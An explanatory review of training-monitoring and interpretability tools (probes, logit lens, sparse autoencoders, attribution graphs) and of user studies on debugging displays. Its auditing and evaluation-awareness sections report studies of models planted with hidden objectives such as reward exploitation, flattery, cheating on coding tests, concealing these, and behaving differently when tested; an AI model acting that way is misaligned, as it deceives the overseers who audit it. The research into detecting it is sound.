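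A third run shows how hard it can be to interpret a collapse. Over 29 steps, the training reward fell from 0.351 in the first five steps to 0.050 in the last five, and exchanges per attempt fell from about 19 to 1. In a typical late attempt, the model wrote commands as part of its text instead of sending them to its tools, so nothing ran. Setup failures were rare throughout, which ruled out the explanation from the earlier run.

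One internal signal, the agreement between two calculations of the same probabilities, weakened in the failing run. The system records the probability the model gave each token when generating it, and the training program later recalculates it. The correlation between the two is normally above 0.99, but it dropped below 0.95 at step 21, eight steps before the developers stopped the run. According to the later analysis, learning had ended at step 17, so the warning would have saved computing time but come too late to prevent the failure. Du and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disagreement helped cause the collapse or resulted from it, and they say their diagnoses don't prove causes.

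The same team used an internal comparison to identify a bug. When LEGO-RL trains a mixture-of-experts model, the recalculation should send each token to the same experts as before. An early version was off by one position and used the experts chosen for the neighbouring token. The system appeared to work normally, but the correlation fell to 0.75, lower than the 0.995 obtained without reusing the choices. The team couldn't identify the mistake from the correlation alone, but a direct comparison showed that only 8% of the expert choices matched. After the fix, 99.6% matched.

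### Divergence and entropy in post-training

Developers call training that adapts an existing language model "post-training". Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends watching several internal signals during this stage. One is routing entropy in each layer, which can reveal that a router has begun to overuse a few experts. Another is how far the model's predictions on a fixed set of neutral texts have moved from those of the original model. The measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

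Σ p × log(p / q).

The divergence is zero if the two sets of token probabilities are the same. If one set gives two possible tokens 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. Verma cautions that a high value shows only that the model has changed, not whether it has become better or worse, and advises comparing runs only at the same training step.

A third signal is the average shift in the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Verma compared two ways of keeping a router stable. Freezing the router after a warm-up period gave a validation score of 0.555, and adding noise to the routing gave 0.650. The shift was negative in the first run and positive in the second, so Verma suggests that its sign predicts how capable the model can become, but acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational.

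The evidence is weaker than that suggests. In the noisy-routing run, the shift was +0.059 at step 100 but −0.086 at step 125, while the validation score stayed high. Verma interprets the reversal as the model settling into a better state. That may be right, but if a negative shift can mean either a limited model or a successful one, it is little use as a warning. With only two runs, the link between the shift's direction and the score could also easily be coincidence.

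Another of Verma's runs shows the danger of acting on an internal signal alone. A rule stopped the run around step 50 because entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices were, had fallen too low. Low entropy can mean a model is repeating itself uselessly. After Verma resumed the run, its validation score rose from 0.586 at step 50 to 0.653 at step 70, the best of the variants in the comparison. The model had probably become more certain because it was improving. Verma now recommends basing such stopping rules on validation scores once a training method has proved stable.

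### What the monitoring costs

Copying alpha and beta into a log adds almost no overhead. Signals from neural networks can take extra computation at every step, and the reported overhead varies widely.

| Tool | What it computes | Added training time |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit | One statistic based on gradients, at every step | Up to about 25% |
| Cockpit | Cheapest full set of plots, at every step | Less than 100% |
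| Cockpit | Middle set, which includes curvature, at every step | About 140% |
| Cockpit | Any set, once per pass through the data | Close to 0% |
| TrainCheck | 100 rules | Usually under 2%, up to 60% for very small models |
| Verma's probes | Divergence, shifts between layers and routing entropy | About 9% |

The Cockpit figures come from a small image network, so they may not apply to large language models. Verma gives the 9% without explaining how it was measured. TrainCheck adds little overhead partly because it tracks only the functions and variables in its rules.

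BLOOM's bug allows a rough estimate of when monitoring is worth the time it adds. Over a run of three and a half months, monitoring that adds 2% takes about 2 days, and monitoring that adds 9% takes almost 10. The bug went unnoticed for 10 days and took 9 more to repair, so detecting it immediately would have saved at most 19 days. The 2% monitoring is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about 11%. For the 9% monitoring, the chance must be above about 50%, unless it also catches other faults.

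Developers can reduce the computing overhead by checking less often. Cockpit's most compute-intensive set of plots causes no major slowdown if it updates only every 64 steps. This would be enough to catch a lasting fault such as BLOOM's mismatched copies, but it could miss a single bad update whose effects then spread through the rest of the run.

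## What if the internal state has no readable meaning?

TrainCheck can check whether two copies of a network's weights match even if nobody knows what the weights mean. But a developer who wants to know why a language model gave a particular answer, or whether it has a hidden bias, needs to know what its numbers mean. These include the weights and also the activations, which the network computes for each input. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, has 32 layers, and each passes on 4,096 activations for every token. That makes about 131,000 activations per token, with no labels to explain what they mean.

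A plot of raw activations would show the mechanism directly, just as a plot of alpha and beta does, but the user would still have to do nearly all the work of answering the question. Looking at one neuron (a single unit of the network) at a time rarely helps, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called "superposition", is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

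Interpretability tools translate activations into something readable, such as a score, a word or a diagram, but the network may never compute what the tool shows. Researchers test whether the translation matters by changing the corresponding pattern of activations and checking whether the network's output changes as expected.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the network's activations. To build one, a developer collects texts with and without the property, runs them through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier on them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

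score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where each h is an activation, each w is a weight that the probe has learned, and b is a constant. If three activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the probe's weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and b is −0.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. A standard formula turns this into a probability of 65%.

A probe's accuracy measures what the probe can extract from the activations, which may not be what the network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cautions that a probe can pick up information left over from earlier processing that later layers never read. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that non-linear probes have recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones, so a linear probe can miss information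 that is there. But *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover anything computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline, such as the same probe trained on random labels.

Probes also rely on the training texts differing only in the property of interest. Otherwise a probe can learn to detect a different property, as Devbunova (2026) found in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* Some researchers use probes to detect whether a model recognises a test, since it might then behave differently than in normal use. They typically train the probe on exam-style questions and ordinary chat requests. Devbunova did this with 1,076 prompts of each kind, matched for length, and the probe labelled 98.8% of the exam questions as tests. But it had learned to detect the format. It also labelled as tests 94.5% of the ordinary requests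 that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and none of the test prompts written as conversation.

This would make the probe nearly useless as an alarm. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are exam-style tests, and 99 of the other 990 have an exam-like format. The probe would flag about 104 requests, and only about 10 of those would be tests.

When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, its error rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. But even this probe may not detect whether a prompt is a test. The "test" prompts came from different datasets than the "ordinary" ones, so the probe could have learned to tell the datasets apart by topic.

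Other probes have similar problems. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes probes that separated true statements from false ones but did much worse on negated versions of the same statements, sometimes worse than guessing. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) finds that the wording of the prompts strongly affects which pattern of activations a probe detects, even when the concept stays the same.

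Researchers can test whether the network uses the pattern by removing it from the activations and watching the model's behaviour. Devbunova cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues in which this removal suppressed a model's tendency to act differently during tests. But Hua and colleagues had trained the model to have that tendency, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models contain such a pattern.

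### The logit lens

The logit lens doesn't require training a classifier because it reuses part of the network. After its last layer, a language model multiplies the activations by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for coming next. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations of earlier layers, which gives the scores the model would produce if the remaining layers were skipped. The usual display is a heatmap of layers against token positions, with the top candidate and its probability in each cell. For "The capital of France is", the top candidate might be something unrelated in the early layers and "Paris" in the later ones.

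The model itself does this calculation at the last layer. At earlier layers, the activations and the matrix both come from the model, but only the tool multiplies them, so the displayed words are the tool's construction. The method assumes that earlier layers encode words in the same way as the last one. This often fails in the first few layers, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the top predictions there as hard to trust. A "tuned lens" corrects for the difference with a learned conversion for each layer, which gives the developer one more component to check.

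The logit lens seems to work better deeper in the network. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used it to check, at each step of a model's written reasoning, whether the model had already settled on the right answer. Its readings agreed with a tuned lens at least 99.2% of the time. At middle layers, they agreed on only 75.6% of steps with Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a separate prompt and has the model decode them. In all the mid-layer disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens didn't, which suggests that a word's presence in the display is better evidence than its absence. But agreement was no higher at the final layers, where the lens should be most reliable, so some of the discrepancy may come from Patchscopes.

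Even when a reading is correct, the information it shows may not affect the answer. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers can overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never rank highly. Researchers test for an effect with "patching", which replaces the activations at one layer and position with those from another prompt. If activations from a prompt about Italy change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", the model uses something at that position to identify the country. But patching replaces all 4,096 activations at once, so it doesn't show that the word in the heatmap mattered.

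### Sparse autoencoder features

With a probe, the developer has to choose the property in advance, and the logit lens can show only tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds its own categories, called features. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activations. The autoencoder tries to rebuild the network's activations from a few features at a time:

activations ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

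Training minimises

squared rebuilding error + λ × (sum of strengths),

where a larger λ forces the autoencoder to use features more sparingly. A typical one might turn 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, with only a hundred or so active for any token.

The network doesn't compute these strengths, and different sets of features can fit equally well. Suppose a layer's two activations are (2.2, 1.6). This vector equals both 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and 2.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1). The training rule selects the first because its strengths add up to 3 instead of 3.8, but the tool's designers chose that rule, so the selection isn't evidence about the network.

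Features don't come with labels either. A person writes them after looking at a feature dashboard. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a typical dashboard in *Circuit Tracing*. It shows passages of text in which the feature is strongly or weakly active, highlights the tokens responsible, and lists the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses.

A feature's label can fit the examples and still be wrong. When studying addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The two are easy to confuse because a number ending in 5 tends to come next in the examples, but only a feature for the sum would also respond to 7 + 8. The team could correct the mistake by plotting the feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but nobody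 can list every possible input for a feature labelled "harmful request".

A more basic doubt is whether the features correspond to anything in the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs found mainly the most common features. This is a problem for debugging because a fault that appears only in unusual situations may involve rare features.

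Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. Some of the restrictions were fairly loose. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The direction could still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its start, so the SAE could have learned quite a lot.

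A stricter test applies SAEs to language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these SAEs could still get interpretability scores close to those from trained models. Better scoring may help. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), some newer measures clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones, though on image data.

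Researchers can intervene on a feature by adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it. If subtracting a "French" feature makes the model switch to English, the direction affects the model's choice of language, but it may not be the quantity the network uses. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the partly random SAEs made targeted edits about as well as normal ones, scoring 0.73 and 0.72 respectively.

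In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic try to replace hand-written labels with generated descriptions. One language model turns an activation into text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text. This removes much of the work of reading dashboards, but a good reconstruction shows only that the second model can use the text. Because the two models train together, they could in principle come to use words differently from how a human reader would understand them.

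### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. Train a "transcoder", which resembles an SAE but predicts a block's output from its input. The blocks are MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each token separately and alternate with attention layers.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs to create a "replacement model".
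3. For the chosen prompt, add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the replacement and the original, and copy the attention shares from the original.
4. Calculate each feature's direct effect on later features and on the answer, by multiplying its strength by the weight that connects them.
5. Remove the parts with little influence on the answer, and group similar features.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows several parallel paths. One combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to get a sum ending in 5. Others estimate the sum at around 92, and together the paths give 95.

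The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features, Claude answered 98. That answer keeps the tens digit, as the graph predicts, and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, but the same logic would predict 92. The graph seems to show correctly which path handles the last digit, but it can't reliably predict the new answer.

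Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. The graph was much worse at predicting effects many layers later. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the layers where the change had the largest effect, which makes a graph easier to confirm. Other researchers can run similar tests with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool that builds attribution graphs and lets users set features to any value.

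### How much of an answer does a graph explain?

Error nodes have no readable meaning, so a graph explains less when more of the influence comes from them. Ameisen and colleagues measure this in two ways. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted toward influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes.

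| Source | Transcoder and model | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Separate transcoder per layer, 18-layer model, one example prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Cross-layer transcoder, same model and prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Improved cross-layer transcoder, Qwen3-8B-Base, mean of 100 prompts | 0.902 | 0.617 |

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest figures. In its graphs, about 62% of the influence on the answer ran from the prompt entirely through features, and the other 38% started at error nodes.

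The replacement score is lower because losses compound along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from readable sources, a two-step path keeps 0.8² = 64% and a four-step path only 0.8⁴ = 41%. A cross-layer transcoder does better partly because its features can contribute directly to all later layers, which shortens the paths.

Even 62% overstates how much a reader would understand. The graphs in these studies take the attention shares as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt and not another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer, B, back to the letter B in the prompt. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover attention.

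Readers also see only part of the graph. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the default pruning settings left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, while less aggressive pruning left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87. In *DifFRACT* (2026), the pruned graphs for an image generator had a median of 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features, too many to take in at a glance.

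A graph can even score perfectly and be wrong. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues show this in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* (2026). They built a tiny network that checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Its first layer compares the inputs in each pair, and its second layer checks that both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the activations perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, so there would be no error nodes and both scores would be 1. But it used no second-layer features and instead mapped the inputs directly to the answer, like a lookup table. A per-layer transcoder kept the two steps separate.

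The training rule encourages such shortcuts. Under the usual penalty, one feature that contributes equally to four layers incurs twice the penalty of a feature that contributes to one layer (√4 = 2), whereas four separate features incur four times the penalty.

Lange and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens in real language models. They examined how Gemma-2-2B predicts the word "sell" in the MIT licence, a standard text for open-source software. With per-layer transcoders, they found general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect in a licence they made up. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation. The interventions support the per-layer account, but as Lange and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows the true mechanism in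 Gemma.

### Audits with and without internal access

Despite these problems, translated state might help people discover things they would miss from outputs alone. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to identify it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had four human teams investigate a model that secretly tried to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded answers. Three teams found the objective. The fourth was the only one that could query the model but not examine its weights or training data. This suggests that deeper access helps, but it is weak evidence about the value of activations in particular, because there were only four teams and the successful ones also had access to the training data.

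In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the models not to admit to it, using one of two methods, one of which worked better than the other. The agent, a small Claude model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if one was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

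With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using any internals. A helper model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text. The five tools that used internals helped noticeably on only one type of model.

| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average effect of internal tools on success |
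|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Some successes don't show up in the averages. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one of these models, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE had shown features related to AI governance in response to generic prompts, which gave the agent the idea of asking about policy. The best argument for translated state is that it can suggest a question the investigator wouldn't have thought to ask. But with varied prompting, the agent identified the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

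The internal tools could also mislead. One of them pushed the model's activations towards honesty, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered model often described misbehaviour it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort following this up. In other cases, the agent had good evidence and didn't use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about coding. A more capable investigator might do better, so these results may understate how useful the tools can be.

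Later results are mixed too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited 163 models with planted biases. All three internal tools helped it find racial bias, but steering the activations lowered the recovery score for age bias by 0.21. Natural language autoencoders look more promising. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, agents using them outperformed the baselines on an auditing benchmark and could succeed without access to the model's training data. However, all of these behaviours were planted, and according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether the benefits carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

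Translated state can add useful information to outputs, but each translation is an inference that may be wrong. The harm from a wrong inference depends on how the developer uses it. If a feature label leads the developer to ask the model a new question, a wrong label wastes a few minutes. But if a program blocks requests whenever a probe flags them, the developer doesn't check each flag first, and with the exam-format probe described earlier, about nine in ten blocks would be mistakes.

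## Does seeing internals help people find faults?

Nobody has tested whether plotting alpha and beta helps developers find bugs in a bandit program. Vares and colleagues left formal user studies for later when they introduced TS-Insight. Vares sketches such a study in the thesis, but nobody seems to have published results since. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other debugging tools and with control-room displays. People in those experiments usually did better with the tool that revealed more about how a system worked, but the comparison groups could usually see some internals too.

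### The study Vares proposes

Each participant would do timed debugging tasks with both TS-Insight and simpler displays, so differences in skill between participants would largely cancel out. The experimenters would record completion times, errors and workload. They would measure workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand and effort.

Vares offers three hypotheses:

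- Developers find implementation errors, such as wrong discounting, faster and more accurately with TS-Insight than with numerical logs alone.
- They classify a choice as exploration or exploitation more accurately with the XAI Snapshot than with a plot of posterior means.
- They notice neglected arms and shifts in behaviour earlier with the barcode and belief plots than with summaries of how often the program chose each arm.

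None of these hypotheses would test the claim about inference distance. The logs already contain every arm's alpha and beta, so a developer who reads only the logs still sees the state. If TS-Insight did better than the logs, we would learn that people read plots faster than columns of numbers, which is worth knowing but isn't a reason to plot the state instead of the success rate. Vares also mentions regret curves as a baseline, but none of the hypotheses uses them.

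The result of the comparison with posterior means would depend mostly on whether the plot marks the chosen arm. Vares defines exploitation by posterior means alone, so a plot of the means that marks the chosen arm gives people enough information to classify every step correctly. Without the mark, they can't do the task.

A more direct test would give two groups the same run with the same planted bug, and show one group alpha and beta and the other group success rates. Some runs should have no bug, because otherwise a display that made everything look suspicious would score well. The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. If 80% of people found the bug from the state and 30% from the success rate, the earlier formula for comparing two rates gives

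n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.5² ≈ 12

people per group. If the figures were 70% and 50%, the experimenters would need about 90 per group.

The choice of bugs could easily decide the result. For example, the state view would almost certainly do better with the idle-arm discounting faults described earlier. A fair study would need some bugs that people could find with either display.

### Asking a program why

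The Whyline is a debugging tool that lets programmers ask why a program did or didn't do something. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes the first version, built for Alice, a programming environment for simple 3D animations. In one example, a programmer is making a Pac-Man game, and Pac fails to shrink when the ghost touches him. She picks "Why didn't Pac resize" from a menu. The tool searches its record of the run and shows that Pac didn't resize because he had already eaten the big dot. She had either forgotten writing that rule or not noticed Pac eat the dot, so the program had no bug.

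The tool shows the user the single state variable that answers her question, so she doesn't have to know which one to look at. A wrong guess can lead to new errors. In two earlier studies of Alice programmers, half of all errors came from false assumptions that people made while debugging other errors.

Ko and Myers gave five people 90 minutes to build the game with the Whyline, and compared them with four people who had done the same without it. The Whyline users completed an average of 3.2 of the six parts, and the others completed 2.25. In six debugging situations that came up in both groups, the Whyline users were 7.8 times as fast. The differences are large, but the groups were tiny and came from separate studies, and Ko and Myers kept improving the tool between sessions.

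The later experiment is better. In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, Ko and Myers (2009) gave 20 master's students in software engineering two real bug reports from a 150,000-line program. Half used the Whyline and the rest used an ordinary debugger, which pauses the program at a chosen line and lets the user step through the code. Ko and Myers built both tools into the same interface to keep everything else equal. Students had up to 30 minutes for each task.

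The easier task was to find out how to remove a checkbox. All ten Whyline users succeeded, compared with three of the ten others, and they took about half as long. In the harder task, a menu listed only one of two items that had the same name. Four Whyline users succeeded and none of the others did. Ko and Myers report both differences as statistically significant, but their chi-squared test is unreliable for groups this small. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.003 for the easier task and 0.09 for the harder one, so only the easier task gives strong evidence by itself.

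Both groups could look at the program's state, but the Whyline also let its users go from a visible symptom to the relevant part of that state. Users of the ordinary debugger had to guess where to pause, and mostly resorted to searching the code for words. They made a median of seven searches in the easier task and eight in the harder one, compared with 0.5 and 1 for Whyline users.

Ko and Myers also measured something close to inference distance. They counted how many dependencies (such as one function calling another) separated each function a participant viewed from the function at the centre of the bug. In the easier task, participants' median distance averaged 2.2 steps with the Whyline and 3.4 with the debugger. The difference was not significant in the harder task, perhaps because so few participants got near the answer.

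Reaching the right code wasn't always enough to understand the bug. People with the ordinary debugger often read the method that contained the bug, decided it was unimportant and never came back to it. Whyline users who found the cause of the harder bug still needed a long time to understand it, because the tool had no information about what the program was supposed to do.

### Raw readings and the relations between them

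Research on industrial control rooms comes closer to comparing different displays of the same system. It tests "ecological interface design", which shows operators the condition of each part of a system and how the parts work together to serve its purpose. The comparison display shows only physical information, such as the readings and settings of individual components.

Suppose a tank receives 10 litres of water a second and releases 7, but its contents grow by only 1 litre a second. The missing 2 litres a second may be leaking out. An operator who sees only the physical readings has to notice that 10 − 7 doesn't equal 1. A functional display could plot the imbalance directly.

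*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) compared a display of physical variables alone with one that added functional information, using DURESS, a simulation of a heating system with two reservoirs. Some participants were experts in the theory of such systems and others were novices. They watched normal, faulty and random events, then diagnosed what had happened and recalled the system's state. The recall test draws on psychological research linking expertise to memory, so good recall suggests that the display suits the way experts think. Vicente concluded that the display with functional information gave more support because it matched the experts' mental model better.

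*Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design* (Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita, 1995) also found that the combined display could support problem solving better. There was some evidence that people needed theoretical expertise to benefit fully. In the second experiment, people who diagnosed faults well with this display tended to start with the overall function and work down to the details. Previous experience with DURESS predicted performance more reliably than anything else in the participants' backgrounds.

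A new display can look good in a short experiment because it is novel, so a longer comparison is useful. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month comparison. Participants started up, adjusted and shut down a later version of the simulation, and dealt with both routine and unusual faults. They detected and compensated for faults faster, and diagnosed them more accurately, with the ecological display than with a traditional diagram of pipes and instruments. Individuals differed a lot, so the average is a poor guide to how much any one operator would gain.

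The benefit also appeared in computing. *Ecological interface design and computer network management* (Duez and Vicente, 2005) tested how well people found faults in a simulation of the University of Toronto's 220-node campus network. Overall, participants detected faults faster with the functional display. When faults were frequent, they also found more of them and diagnosed them more accurately.

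These experiments support showing how a system works, but they also suggest that its raw variables are not always the best thing to plot. The people who did worse could already see the physical state directly, but they had to work out the relations between variables themselves, like the person watching the water tank in the example from Hutchins and colleagues. A functional display for a bandit would add derived quantities to alpha and beta, such as the plot of update errors suggested earlier.

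The functional displays also contained more information in total, so the experiments can't show whether operators would have done as well with the functional information alone.

### Watching Bayesian inference as it runs

The experiment closest to Vares's setting concerns programs that estimate posteriors. Two numbers are enough to describe a Beta posterior, but most statistical models have posteriors that can't be described so simply. A common alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes a long random walk through possible values of the unknown quantities and spends more time among the more probable ones. The values it visits approximate the posterior.

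Each step of the walk starts from the current values, so a plot of those values over time shows the walk's internal state. The values also make up the result, so state and outcome are harder to separate than in a bandit. A long flat stretch in the plot means the walk got stuck. When this happens, the program raises no error and can return a badly wrong posterior.

Nussbaumer, Böck and Cito built InferLog Holmes, a tool that plots these values during a run (*Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging*, 2026). It also warns about likely problems, suggests fixes and tracks quantities such as the share of proposed steps that the algorithm accepts. They tested it with 18 people: eight students who had taken a relevant course, seven researchers and three practitioners. Each person had up to 30 minutes for each of three faulty programs, in random order. For the first task, they could use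 any tools except InferLog Holmes. For the other two, they could use InferLog Holmes as well.

| Task | Unknown quantities | Faults fixed without InferLog Holmes | Faults fixed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, linear regression | 3 | 67% | 92% |
| B, signal detection | 20 | 6% | 69% |
| C, effects of coaching in eight schools | 10 | 6% | 75% |

Six people attempted each task without the tool and twelve with it. The 6% figures mean that one of the six fixed a third of the faults and the other five fixed none. On task A, four of the six succeeded without the tool and eleven of the twelve succeeded with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The differences for the other two tasks are statistically significant.

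People also noticed problems sooner. In the first five minutes, they detected a fault in 83% of attempts with the tool and 6% without it. Nussbaumer and colleagues estimate that the tool made a person 30 times as likely to find a first fault at any given moment. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 134, so the effect looks large but its size is very uncertain.

The order of the tasks is a serious weakness. Everybody did the first task without InferLog Holmes, so they had already practised on one faulty program before they got the tool. Nussbaumer and colleagues used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of the tool from that of learning, and estimated that the tool raised the chance of solving a given problem by 39 to 49 percentage points. But nobody did a second or third task without the tool, so the effect of practice alone can't be measured directly from the data.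 Half the participants should have started with the tool, or a separate group should have done all three tasks without it.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the state. Participants without InferLog Holmes could plot the same values with existing software, but they had to write code and wait for the run to finish. InferLog Holmes removed that work, and for some faults it also pointed to the line at fault and suggested replacement code. Someone could follow the suggestion without understanding the plots.

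The live plots probably did help people investigate instead of waiting. People with the tool spent 54% to 61% of their time with a run in progress, compared with 23% to 27% for people without it. They also cancelled more bad runs early. TS-Insight can't offer this benefit until its developers add their planned real-time view.

Participants had to decide whether anything was wrong with each program, but all three programs contained faults. The experiment therefore couldn't measure how often the warnings would lead people to "fix" a correct program. Four participants said that warnings shown during a run had misled them, and one said the same about warnings shown afterwards.

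### When seeing more makes people worse

The main evidence against transparency comes from people judging predictions. In a series of experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model's predictions. Some saw how the model combined its inputs, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction from an otherwise identical model.

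People who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them. Seeing the workings of a simple model did help people predict its output.

The information shown may also have been poorly suited to the task. For example, a model might add $300,000 for every bathroom, which could work well for ordinary apartments but give an absurd price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Someone who sees the formula can confirm that the sum is correct and still miss that the price is wrong. The formula might even distract them from the odd number of bathrooms, which is the best clue.

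Professionals can misread internals too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two popular tools for explaining models, then surveyed 197 more. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed. TS-Insight carries a similar risk, since the errors in its belief band, for example, could lead a trusting developer to conclude that correct sampling code is faulty.

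Users' enthusiasm isn't a good guide to whether a tool works. Amershi, Chickering and colleagues (2015) tested *ModelTracker*, which displays a model's performance on individual examples. Participants preferred it to traditional tools but built about equally good models with either. This shows that people can prefer a tool that doesn't improve their results, but it is little evidence about showing internal state, because ModelTracker mostly shows outcomes in detail. In the Java experiment, eight of the ten Whyline users praised the tool without being asked, but the number of bugs they solved is much better evidence that it works.

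One of the thesis's hypotheses is that visualization can increase trust by letting people verify, explain and diagnose the algorithm's behaviour. Experimenters should collect trust ratings for both correct and faulty runs, because if they only asked people how much they trusted the program, a display that made a broken bandit look reliable would count as a success. If a display raises average trust from 5 to 7 out of 10 on both kinds of run, it has made people trust faulty runs more without helping them tell the two apart. A rating of 8 for correct runs and 3 for faulty ones would show that people could tell the difference.

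### What might explain the mixed results

The kind of task probably matters most. A developer checking whether a reward went to the right arm is asking about the mechanism, which includes alpha and beta. A person judging an apartment price needs to know about apartments, and can learn only so much from the formula. Alpha and beta would give the same developer little help in deciding whether a recommended paper is relevant. So the results of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues don't refute Vares's claim about debugging, but they are a good reason not to extend it to the experts who label the papers.

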